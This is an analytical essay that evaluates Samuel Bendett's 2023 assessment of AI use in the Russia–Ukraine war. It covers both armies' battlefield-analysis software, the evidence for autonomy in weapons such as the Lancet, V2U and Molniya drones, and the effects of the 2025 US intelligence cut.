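# Samuel Bendett's 2023 assessment of AI in the Russia–Ukraine war

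## What did Samuel Bendett argue in 2023, and on what evidence?

*Roles and Implications of AI in the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict* is an essay by Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, on how the Russian and Ukrainian armies were using artificial intelligence. Russia Matters, a project of Harvard University's Belfer Center, published it on 20 July 2023. Bendett argued that AI mattered in the war mainly for analysing data, that Ukraine seemed to be getting more out of it than Russia, and that people still made the final decisions. He also doubted most of the claims made at the time about Russian weapons that find their own targets.

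Bendett works in the Russia Studies Program at CNA, a research organisation funded by the US government, and is an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to CNA's profile *Samuel Bendett*, his fields include uncrewed and robotic military systems and Russian military AI. He is also a native Russian speaker, which is useful because much of the public material on Russian military AI is in Russian. He had already written a long survey with seven co-authors, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), and his programme at CNA published a biweekly newsletter, *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2021), that relied on publicly available Russian-language sources. The 2023 essay grew out of this way of working and shares its strengths and blind spots.

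### The war in July 2023

The war passed its 500th day on 8 July 2023. In that day's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 8, 2023*, the daily bulletin of the Institute for the Study of War, Hird, Stepanenko and colleagues (2023) described Ukrainian counterattacks along most of the front against Russian troops who were mainly trying to hold what they had taken. Progress was slow. Ukraine's deputy defence minister reported an advance of just over a kilometre south of the city of Bakhmut, and a senior Pentagon official said it was "too early to judge" the counteroffensive. UN News' *‘Grim milestone’ as Ukraine war reaches 500-day mark* (2023) reported that the UN human rights office had recorded 9,177 civilians killed and 15,993 injured by the end of June.

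Both armies flew large numbers of drones, and nearly all of the small ones were flown by remote pilots. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a cheap attack drone whose pilot sees through its camera. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself by striking it. Electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio links and satellite navigation, threatened all of them. In *Meatgrinder* (May 2023), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front, most of them aimed at drones. They put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month.

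Bendett mentions electronic warfare once, as a field in which AI reportedly helps Ukraine. He does not make the argument that jamming gives both armies a reason to automate more of a drone's work. That argument rests on the fact that a jammed drone can no longer send back images or receive commands. Its makers can respond with a better radio or with software that keeps the drone working when the radio fails.

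### Software that informs people and software that picks targets

The essay uses "AI" for two very different things. One is software that sorts information for people. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, scans drone video or satellite images and flags whatever looks like a tank. This is called computer vision. An analyst looks at the flag, a commander decides what to do about it, and a gun crew fires. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, several people still have a chance to notice.

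The other is software inside a weapon that chooses what to hit. The standard American definitions are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive in force when Bendett wrote. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has switched it on, can choose its targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track the target, time the shot, or steer the last part of the flight (terminal guidance) by itself.

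The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the same scheme in more familiar terms. With a human in the loop, a person picks the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after launch. These are American categories, and governments have not agreed on an international definition.

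The same drone can be semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive, depending on its orders. If a pilot marks a truck on the screen and the drone follows that truck through jamming until it hits, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the pilot sends it over a road with orders to hit any truck, it is autonomous, because a general class of targets does not count as a selected group. The camera, the processor and perhaps even the neural network are identical in both cases, so an outsider who examines the hardware can learn what the weapon could do, but much less about what its crew lets it do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive says an operator must approve each engagement.

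### The argument

Bendett argues that AI is useful in the war because it sorts information from drones, satellites, phones and soldiers, which produce more than people can read in time. His Ukrainian examples are object recognition in satellite images, geolocation of social media posts, facial recognition of dead Russian soldiers, and language software that processes unencrypted Russian radio traffic. American companies, including Palantir and Clearview AI, supplied much of this technology. He says it gives Ukrainian forces a better common operating picture, a shared and current map of friendly and enemy forces, which helps them respond faster to Russian moves.

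From this he concludes that Ukraine "seems to be gaining more" than Russia. He ties this success closely to Western help and is unsure whether Ukraine would have done as well without it. But he also credits Ukrainian developers with Kropyva, a program for sharing information, and with an app that recognises Russian troops in satellite images. The companies benefited too, because they could watch their products at work in a conventional war between comparable armies, which until then they had mostly done in simulations.

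The Russian half of the essay is largely about ambitions. Russia's defence ministry wanted AI to analyse data for human operators, and some Russian experts expected robots to eventually take over combat decisions. Bendett finds little sign of this at the front. He examines claims of battlefield autonomy for the Lancet and KUB-BLA loitering munitions and the Marker ground robot, and accepts none as proven.

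In mid-2023 both sides flew drones in groups, with one or more operators piloting them. In his forecast, Bendett calls autonomous swarms, in which drones share data and divide tasks among themselves, a "natural evolution" that both sides had in mind. He thought swarms might come from the volunteer groups that build and buy equipment for each army as well as from official laboratories.

Bendett calls AI "an enabler and not the tip-of-the-spear solution" in a war where infantry and conventional weapons take ground slowly, much as in the two world wars. He adds that advanced technology has little effect if the enemy adapts to it or will commit whatever resources it takes to keep the front where it is. He writes that human operators were making the final decisions, with AI supplying analysis. He thinks human control is essential to ethical use by the West, and he wants the United States and its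 allies to agree on how their own forces may use AI.

### What the evidence can bear

Much of what Bendett reports about Ukraine comes from officials and companies that wanted it known. Ukrainian officials talked openly about AI, and a country that depends on foreign weapons has good reason to appear skilled with technology. The companies had products to sell. The largest single claim comes from Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, who said in February 2023 that his company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine," as Dastin (2023) reported for Reuters. Bendett writes that Karp "admitted" this, although Karp was promoting his company's product. Karp also used Russia as his example of an army at "a massive disadvantage" against an enemy with digital targeting, according to AI Business' *Palantir CEO*. Because he sells targeting software, he is a poor witness on whether Russia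 has any. Karp was more cautious by May 2026, when he told United24 Media that Ukraine had built its own targeting systems.

The claims may still be largely true, but Bendett has no figures showing how many targets the software found, how many it got wrong, how much time it saved, or whether units without it did worse.

Bendett's evidence on Russia consisted of ministry statements, posts on Telegram (the messaging service where much Russian war commentary appears) and the scarcity of confirmed use. Some of the material was older than the war. The passage on robots replacing human fighters closely follows his own earlier paper, Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use*, and relies on a Russian research official's 2020 remark. But he does test the Russian claims. In June 2023, Telegram channels reported that one Lancet could spot a target with a neural network and pass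 the image to a second Lancet for the strike. Bendett grants that this sounds technically credible but points out that other types of drone usually scout for Lancets. This is a good check, but he doesn't apply a similar one to Karp's claims.

He also counts different things on each side. He credits Ukraine with Kropyva, although he describes it only as information-sharing software, but leaves out Strelets, a comparable Russian fire-coordination system. Watling and Reynolds found that Russian artillery was working much more closely with its drones and that Strelets appeared to be the key, though they do not call it AI. Had Bendett compared how well each army moved information from drone to gun, whether or not the software was called AI, the gap would probably have looked smaller. The RUSI findings also lean to one side, since they came mainly from interviews with Ukrainian units and observation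 of them, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia's army has adapted. Here is what Ukraine faces* (2023) explains. Soldiers under fire can tell that shells are arriving sooner, but not what software the enemy is using.

How much, then, should Russian silence count? It depends on how likely the silence would have been if Russia was in fact using AI. Take some invented numbers. A reader starts at even odds that Russian headquarters used AI to sort drone footage, and thinks the ministry could keep such use out of sight four times in five. If there was no use, silence is certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance of use after hearing nothing is

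(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44.

The silence has barely changed the estimate for data analysis, but it is stronger evidence about weapons, because they leave video and wreckage that the enemy can study. If widespread use of a self-targeting drone would have stayed hidden only one time in five, the same calculation puts the probability of such use at about 0.17. Bendett's doubts about the Lancet are therefore better supported than any conclusion about Russian data analysis could be. However, a strike video may look the same whether a pilot or a program steered the last few seconds.

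Bendett allows in the 2023 essay that Russia's approach may resemble Ukraine's without the publicity. Just before the invasion, he had told Politico that Russia would definitely use AI to help analyse battlefield data, as Fortune (2022) recounted. In CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (May 2024), he still found it often difficult to estimate whether the ministry had used AI-enabled weapons at all. To judge that Ukraine was gaining more, he needed some estimate of what Russia was gaining, and he had almost no evidence for one. His evidence supports the narrower claim that Ukraine's use was far more visible and that Ukraine had better access to Western suppliers.

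Visible evidence also goes out of date quickly. The summary line for another of his articles on the invasion, *Where Are Russia's Drones?*, in Defense One's *Samuel Bendett* archive, mentions "scant evidence" of Russian skill with uncrewed aircraft. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Russia significantly expanded its use of uncrewed systems and electronic warfare in the second year of the war.

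### Hedges, and judgments that events can test

Bendett was cautious about outcomes. He wrote that Ukraine "seems" to be ahead, and he thought it too early to say whether the edge would bring significant gains against entrenched troops. He qualified his claims about Russian capabilities with "apparently" and "allegedly", but stated without qualification that Ukraine's AI analysis was producing "accurate reaction to Russian forces' movements and tactics."

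Bendett also states flatly that humans remain in control, but he describes no unit, procedure or rule that would show it. In his introduction he says Ukraine has kept people in charge, while in his conclusion he makes the claim about "the use of AI in Ukraine", which could mean both armies. He doesn't say how long an operator has to decide or what the operator sees before deciding.

His view that people *should* decide is a value judgment, and events cannot refute it. Most of the rest can be checked. Some of these judgments describe July 2023, so later disclosures may correct them, and others are predictions:

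- AI serves in this war mainly to analyse data for people.
- Ukraine gains more from AI than Russia does, and owes much of that to Western companies.
- Claims that Russian weapons find their own targets lack proof, and the Marker robot is likelier to serve as a stationary base for reconnaissance drones than to drive itself into combat.
- Groups of piloted drones will develop into autonomous swarms, possibly through the work of volunteers.
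- AI helps the infantry and conventional weapons that fight the war, and does not replace them.
- Operators make the final decisions.
- The Russian ministry is centralising its work on military AI, and it borrows from American practice.
- AI's part in the war will grow.

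## How do Ukraine and Russia use AI to analyse the battlefield?

Bendett's main claim is that AI helps people handle the large amount of information collected about the battlefield. A Ukrainian commander can locate a Russian truck parked under trees from drone video, a satellite photo, its driver's conversation on an open radio channel, or a picture posted online. AI does more of the work for some of these sources than for others.

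### From a camera or a radio to a map

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and American and Ukrainian manufacturers. It describes computer vision software that flags vehicles and guns in drone footage. The software also puts videos with a lot of activity ahead of flights over empty fields in the queue, so analysts spend less time watching empty footage.

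Finding the truck's coordinates requires only geometry, not AI. The drone records its position, height and camera angle. Over flat ground, a camera at 300 m that points 30 degrees below the horizon is aimed at a spot 300 / tan 30° ≈ 520 m away horizontally. A one-degree error in the recorded angle moves the calculated spot by about 20 m, which matters a good deal to a gun crew.

A person then checks the result. *Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) describes this step from an assignment with Security Assistance Group–Ukraine, an American-led military aid command. An operator has thirty live videos on one screen, and an alert flashes when the software finds a probable vehicle in another crew's video. Someone identifies the object and publishes it to a shared map with its coordinates, the time, a picture and the name of the reporting account. Every unit with permission sees it at once, and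 a local commander who already has the authority can order a strike. In the usual American procedure, the report goes up through several headquarters before the order comes back down, and the vehicle may have left by then.

Satellite images go through the same kind of object recognition. Intercepted radio conversations require different software, which turns speech into text and then picks out names, places and equipment. CSIS gives the example of Griselda, a Ukrainian system that processes intercepted Russian conversations and thousands of messages that Ukrainian soldiers post in group chats. Its founder says it cuts human labour by 99 percent. But a village name in a conversation gives a much less precise location than a point in a video, so crews send drones to confirm what is there. Social media posts are also imprecise unless a photograph shows buildings or roads that an analyst can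 match with a satellite image.

Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and cruise missiles, is one of the few of these systems with a published error rate. CSIS gives its false-positive rate as 1.6 percent but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If 1.6 percent of alarms are false, its alarms are very reliable. If 1.6 percent of harmless sounds set it off, a station that picks up 990 harmless sounds and 10 drones would raise about 16 false alarms and at most 10 real ones.

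### The companies in Bendett's essay

Palantir's software combines data that others collect. Dastin reported in 2023 that the company marketed it as a way to see an army's positions using satellite and social media feeds. At Davos that January, Mykhailo Fedorov, then a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, said the army used information in systems such as Palantir's to decide what to do. Fedorov's statement supports the claim that Ukraine used the software, but not Karp's claim that it did "most of the targeting". In UNITED24 Media's *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine* (2026), Karp himself later said of Ukraine's targeting system that "a large part was built by them".

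Fedorov, by then defence minister, said in May 2026 that Ukraine had brought Palantir's technology into its planning of strikes deep inside Russia, according to Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026). Ukraine is also trying to replace some of that technology. *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026) describes a Ukrainian system for battle planning, the one layer of the country's military software that Amir says Palantir still owns.

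Planet Labs, BlackSky and Maxar supplied satellite pictures and analysis. Primer, another American company, used language software to analyse unencrypted Russian radio traffic, much as Griselda does. Bendett takes all these examples from public reporting.

The other two American examples have little to do with the map. The Ukrainian military used Clearview AI, which compares a face with a large collection of internet photographs, to identify dead Russian soldiers. Bendett adds that it helped to uncover Russian assailants and counter misinformation. He doesn't say how often it named the wrong person, which is a serious omission because the result may reach a dead man's family. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Ukraine's cyber defences had held because of AI-enhanced threat intelligence and the quick distribution of protective software. But Microsoft sells products in this field, and because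 Ukraine benefited from both measures, the outcome doesn't show how much the AI contributed.

There is better evidence that Kropyva, a Ukrainian system, is actually used. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* reports that it first became popular with artillery units and that a defence ministry survey placed it among the army's three most-used combat systems. Kropyva exchanges data with other Ukrainian systems, but CSIS doesn't describe any AI in it.

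### Delta and the value of labelled video

The shared map in Andreasen's example is Delta, which Bendett doesn't mention in his essay. Engineers from the volunteer group Aerorozvidka started it in 2016 to help soldiers in the Donbas region, according to CSIS, although CEPA's *The Heart of War* dates an early version to 2015. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, and the whole defence sector officially adopted it in August 2024. Staff at centres in eight cities combine the reports Delta receives from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors and scouts. Soldiers can open the map on a phone.

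Delta began as a map that people filled in by hand, and AI was added later. In 2024 the developers connected it to Vezha, a platform for live drone video created by a territorial defence battalion. Avengers, the ministry's recognition software, scans the streams and raises alerts. The ministry said in September 2024 that Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, or roughly 52,000 a month. CSIS reports that military personnel were entering more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. On these figures, automatic detections came to less than a tenth of manual entries, though the two counts may overlap and both probably include the same vehicle many times.

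The software has probably taken on more work since then. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (October 2026) cites ministry figures of more than 50,000 video streams a month. It also repeats a 2025 claim that Avengers could identify about 70 percent of enemy equipment in video and detect an object in 2.2 seconds. The 70 percent figure leaves out false alarms, which an analyst would also want to know about, because software can find nearly all the equipment if it flags many other objects by mistake.

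A better measure is the time between reporting a Russian position and firing the first artillery rounds at it. In *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps says this once took at least 20 minutes and now takes three to five. But the shared map and chat could account for much of that gain, even without AI.

Recognition software also needs a constant supply of new examples. The Avengers team began in 2022 as volunteers who labelled footage from roadside cameras, which showed Russian columns driving through northern Ukraine. When the Russians withdrew from the north, that footage and the models trained on it became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone video, where tanks appear from above, at varying sizes and often under netting. It wrote common rules for labelling, built a large dataset, and kept a separate set of pictures for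 testing, because a model can score well on pictures it was trained on and still fail on new ones. The team also found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, worked better than a single large one.

By 2026 Ukraine was treating this collection as something to trade. Bendett had written in 2023 about Western companies gaining experience from Ukraine's war, and Ukraine was now setting the terms on which they and their governments could learn from it. On 12 March Fedorov announced that foreign partners could use the collection to train their own models. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, described millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Partners train models on a ministry platform without direct access to the sensitive databases, and the full collection stays under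 Ukrainian control, CEPA adds. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, call the data strategic leverage. Britain signed an agreement in August that will give it access, and it is considering using the data for target identification, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

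### How Glaz and Groza direct Russian artillery

Russia's best-documented equivalent is a pair of programs called Glaz ("eye") and Groza ("thunderstorm"). Their developer is unknown. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* dates their development to 2023 and the first trials in operational units to early 2024, so Bendett could hardly have known about them. The study draws on Russian military journals and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups, and it sets out how a strike works:

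1. A drone pilot runs Glaz on the drone's remote controller. On seeing a target, the pilot puts the crosshair on it and marks it with one click.
2. Glaz calculates the target's coordinates from the drone's flight data and sends them to a teammate with a tablet.
3. Groza, on the tablet, shows the target on a map. It looks up the gun's firing tables, which list how far a shell flies at each setting, and calculates the range, direction and elevation.
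4. The fire direction officer sends these to the gun crew, who fire.
5. Suppose the shell lands 60 m short. The pilot moves the crosshair to the point of impact and sends the correction, and Groza turns it into new settings for the next shot.

Before the software, soldiers worked out positions by hand and read corrections over the radio. CSIS says it cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Drone units and artillery batteries were using it routinely by August 2025, and Russian military schools teach it. In the sequence above, a person finds the target and the program does arithmetic. None of the steps requires a neural network, but they produce the faster response to enemy movements that Bendett credits to Ukraine's AI.

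Russia wants to add AI to its battlefield analysis. In August 2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, a system meant to put drone video, satellite data and other intelligence on one map for tactical commanders. The ministry planned field trials that autumn, followed by large-scale production. *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, a paper from NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, compares Svod's purpose to that of Ukraine's Delta system. It finds that Svod's "AI" mostly filters data and ranks targets, and warns that jamming could quickly make the system less useful if it needs fast data links.

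Belousov also ordered a database of the losses that Russian drones inflict. In a ministry video from August 2025, staff showed him software that gathers pilots' reports automatically. The system links each pilot's footage to a personal number, which makes false claims harder and lets instructors follow the pilot's progress. The footage also provides material for training AI. CSIS thinks the video was probably partly propaganda, but it is a useful sign of what the ministry was building. Ukraine's volunteers had begun labelling footage three years earlier.

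### Was Ukraine ahead?

The strongest evidence for Bendett's first claim comes from Russian military scholars. By early 2025, they were writing that their forces were about 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones and tactical units, and they named Delta as one of the systems Ukraine already had in the field. They had no interest in flattering Ukraine, although people who want money for a new system have a reason to describe a gap. Their estimate doesn't compare the two armies' image recognition.

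Russia may be closer to Ukraine in analysing images and sound. Russian specialists rate their own software for this at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, where 9 means proven in use, but they rate their language software at only 1 to 3. If they are right, Ukraine's clearest lead is in tools like Griselda that extract information from text and speech. That lead may narrow, since Russian developers are already adapting the freely downloadable models Qwen, Mistral and LLaMA for military use.

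CSIS concludes that Russia is often slower to invent a tool but quick to spread one that works. The NATO paper agrees, though it cites the CSIS study. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, says in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* that Russia is developing an equivalent to Delta but that Ukraine retains an edge. Much of the outside evidence on the gap therefore comes from one researcher. Nobody has timed both armies the same way. The Ukrainian officer counted from the report of a target to the first shot, while CSIS timed the Russian side from detection to impact.

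Bendett was right that Ukraine led, although his evidence couldn't establish it. Ukraine's lead was largest in sharing one picture of the battlefield across a whole army. The lead looks small between a single drone team and its artillery battery, where a delay of a few minutes is now normal on both sides.

### What happened when American intelligence stopped

Bendett's second claim, that Ukraine's success depended on Western help, was tested in March 2025, when the United States tried to push Ukraine towards negotiations by freezing military aid and then, on 5 March, stopping intelligence sharing. A day later Ukraine lost access to the portal where the US government shares commercial satellite images it has bought, including Maxar's, as Seyler (2025) reported for ABC News. Maxar told Arab News that its other customer programmes were unchanged, and Ukraine could reportedly still use images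 it had paid for itself. The portal was open again by 12 March, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*.

Soldiers at the front mostly reported little change after the US intelligence cut. In the Kyiv Independent's *‘We will adapt’ — Ukraine’s soldiers say after US intel cut* (2025), an artilleryman in Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine then held, says, "My drones give me the intelligence." Others pointed to Delta. The problems began farther from the front. Officers told reporters that American coordinates for HIMARS rocket launchers had stopped coming, and one working in Kursk had last received, on 3 March, a coordinate for a long-range drone strike, the Daily Herald reported. Ukraine also risked losing early warning of missile attacks, because it keeps many radars off to hide them and turns them on when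 satellites detect a launch.

Five senior Western and Ukrainian officials and officers told *Time* that the US cut in intelligence sharing had helped Russian troops advance, with the worst effects in Kursk. Harward, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 8, 2025*, could not verify this, though they had seen no reports of HIMARS strikes supporting Ukrainian troops there on 7 and 8 March. Russia had been attacking in Kursk for seven months and was stepping up its offensive that week, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the cut helped its troops. CNN's sources said that Washington was still sharing some defensive intelligence. The cut was short and partial, and a longer one might have hurt Ukraine more.

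Even so, the episode narrows Bendett's claim. By 2025 Ukraine could find targets near the front with its own drones and software, but it depended on the United States for targets and warnings from far behind the front. Palantir's work on deep strikes also concerns these distant targets. Washington had withheld images and coordinates, and the reports don't mention any loss of analysis software. The cut didn't test Delta's dependence on foreign services. Its servers are abroad, and many front-line users reach it through Starlink, the American satellite internet service.

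Ukraine has since looked for other suppliers of intelligence. In January 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said that France was providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, according to Reuters' *Macron says France now providing two thirds of intelligence to Ukraine* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *FT: Europe mobilizes intelligence agencies* (2026) reports that Kyrylo Budanov, who became President Zelensky's chief of staff, had said a month earlier that Kyiv remained critically dependent. A share of all intelligence is a poor measure of this dependence, because a single missile warning can matter more than a large number of photographs.

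### Hiking maps and gaming chats

Bendett wanted Western armies to consider how much commercial technology can do in a war, because both sides had adopted it so quickly. Russian soldiers, for example, planned routes and marked targets with AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. Both were cheap, familiar and immediately available, while the defence ministry's own institutes were slow to write software.

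The army also did not control these tools. In early 2025 a copy of AlpineQuest containing spyware circulated among Russian troops and sent their locations, contacts and files to whoever had planted it. The Russian government banned Discord in 2024, which disrupted its own drone units, and many of them kept using it through VPNs because they had nothing as good. Volunteers then wrote ZOV Maps to replace AlpineQuest, and it now works with Groza. Glaz still runs on the controllers of Chinese commercial drones.

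Ukraine has had a milder version of the same problem. Its soldiers use personal and donated phones, so the Delta team built a secure compartment that lets the army install its own apps and erase them if a phone goes missing. State ownership brought bureaucracy and trouble hiring engineers, but CSIS found that Delta developed faster under the ministry than under volunteers alone. This adds to Bendett's lesson by showing that both armies got working tools from commercial and volunteer software within weeks or months, but then needed the state to secure the software, train people to use it and keep it running.

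## How autonomous are the weapons on each side?

Delta and Groza give information to people, who then decide whether to fire. Bendett was much more sceptical of claims that Russia had put such software in the weapons themselves. "Autonomous" is a loose word here because software can take over one of the jobs involved in flying an attack drone and leave the rest to a pilot. These jobs include target recognition, target selection, terminal guidance, coordination with other drones, and navigation without satellite positioning, for example by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

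### Why jamming favours automation

An FPV pilot's video and command links tend to fail near the target, because the enemy puts its jammers there and the low-flying drone drops behind hills and buildings. If a drone flying at 100 km/h loses its link 300 m from a truck driving at 36 km/h, it needs another 11 seconds to get there, and the truck moves about 110 m in that time. Terminal guidance lets the drone follow the truck for those 11 seconds. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024, found standard models "highly susceptible" to jamming, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). Bendett's 2023 essay doesn't make this argument for machine vision, but he made it in a Newsweek article by Cook (2024), *Ukraine's AI Drone Gamble*, where he said the main goal was to end the drone's dependence on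 its operator and on navigation satellites.

Controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming. Russia was the first to use such drones at scale, in the Kursk region in 2024, and Ukraine copied them. Bondar said at an event recorded in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025) that Ukrainian makers claim ranges of up to 40 or 50 km. She called AI "really hard" and the cable a much simpler solution, although the spool is heavy and leaves less room for explosives.

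Both armies also want to save labour. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a typical FPV strike takes three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. Terminal guidance doesn't reduce the crew, because a pilot still has to fly the drone to the target. To free its pilots, an army must also automate navigation and target selection.

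### Lancet, KUB-BLA and Marker

Bendett doubted the Telegram story that one Lancet-3 had used a neural network to scout for another, because ZALA and Orlan-10 drones usually did the scouting. Bondar's 2026 CSIS paper, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, supports him. It describes a reconnaissance drone sending video to a ground station, which then passes the chosen target's coordinates and picture to the Lancet. People remain involved in the decision to attack.

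The Lancet seems to have some AI for the last seconds of its flight. One operator said in an interview that he can switch on an aid called "Ira" in the final approach and that it "takes over and does the job," even against fast armoured vehicles. CSIS connects the name with IRRA, software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, puts in civilian drones to spot fires and damaged energy equipment, but the similar name is weak evidence that the software is the same.

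ZALA also reports that Lancets have hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like the work of a person steering than of a program. Both accounts may be true, since the operator can choose when to turn on the guidance aid.

In 2022, some people feared that the KUB-BLA, another loitering munition, could identify targets by itself. Bendett replied that Russia had used it rarely and often ineffectively, so its use had not confirmed this ability. By May 2025, he was listing it (spelled "KYB" in the CSIS transcript) with the Lancet among the munitions that Russia used in large numbers. This weakens his argument about rare use, but wider use doesn't show that the drone picks its own targets.

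Marker is a ground robot, and in 2023 it was Russia's flagship project for computer vision and autonomous movement. Groups of Markers had allegedly crossed difficult terrain by themselves in tests in 2021, and a volunteer organisation was trying the robot out in eastern Ukraine. Bendett thought it more likely to end up as a stationary drone base. Whether or not anyone used it that way, he was right to doubt that it represented the future of ground combat. He told the CSIS audience in 2025 that most ground robots at the front were small and cheap. Most carried supplies, laid mines or blew themselves up, and few fought. Russia's defence minister had said that the best ones he had seen were built by soldiers at the front. Bondar said armed robots had done badly because it is very hard to shoot accurately from a small vehicle moving over rough ground.

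### The V2U

The V2U's autonomy is harder to doubt. This small winged drone carries a warhead of up to 3 kg for 40 to 60 km. The ones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no communication equipment, according to CSIS, so nobody could have approved their targets in flight or called them back.

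The V2U drone contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots. The computer reportedly ran YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that finds and labels objects in images. A laser altimeter helped the drone fly low without satellite navigation. The evidence that the V2U chooses targets comes from its recognition software and from how the drones behaved. The lack of a modem doesn't prove it, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either.

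CSIS describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. It treats this as a decision by the group. But V2Us intercepted one and two months later still had modems, so a person may have intervened. In Jacobsen's *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War*, Bendett, interviewed in late 2025, pointed out that Russia didn't acknowledge the V2U and that most of what outsiders knew about it came from Ukraine.

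### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is the Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood. Russian volunteers designed it in garages, and the state paid for mass production. Early versions reportedly cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. The ordinary Molniya has simple terminal guidance. Once the operator locks onto a target, the software follows a moving patch that stands out from its background, without identifying it as a truck or a tank.

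On 6 July 2026 a Molniya with more advanced software exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises how Ukrainian experts think the drone worked:

1. Before launch, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, in this case the petrol station.
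2. On the way, the drone can use terrain images stored in its computer to stay on course.
3. Near the station, the software looks for an object that its developers have trained it to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steers towards it.

The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there before reaching the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

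Investigators found a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer but no antenna for contacting an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting, so radio control is very unlikely. The claim that the drone chose its target depends mostly on its code. Ukrainian officials said the computer was unencrypted, so experts could read which kinds of objects the drone would attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the module in each, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. But the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Outsiders have good evidence that Russia was flying drones of this type, though they rely on Ukrainian officials for what was inside that one.

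It is also unclear how much the software chose. A person picked the station, and the software picked the tank. Under the American directive, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous if its operator had selected the tanks at that one station, but autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank it recognised.

Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia caused with no human in the loop. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. Her study had linked the V2U to "civilian casualties" in April, though that phrase can include injuries.

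### American parts in Russian drones

The Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the module in Russia and can't trace every unit sold by resellers. Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in the new S-71M cruise missile. Markings on the module date it to March 2025, long after the West restricted such exports.

CSIS looked for parts of this kind in a Ukrainian intelligence database of more than 5,350 electronic components from captured Russian weapons. It kept the drone components that could support AI, which left 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors, 705 in all. Companies based in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. That comes to roughly 394 parts, or 56 percent of the total. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent.

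These figures show where the makers are headquartered, not who sold the parts to Russia. CSIS names China as the main route by which restricted chips arrive. The 705 parts don't imply hundreds of autonomous drones, because the count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, as well as sensors such as accelerometers, which any small drone needs to fly level. The Jetson modules are much better evidence of autonomy because they can process video quickly enough to guide a drone in flight.

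### Ukraine's drones

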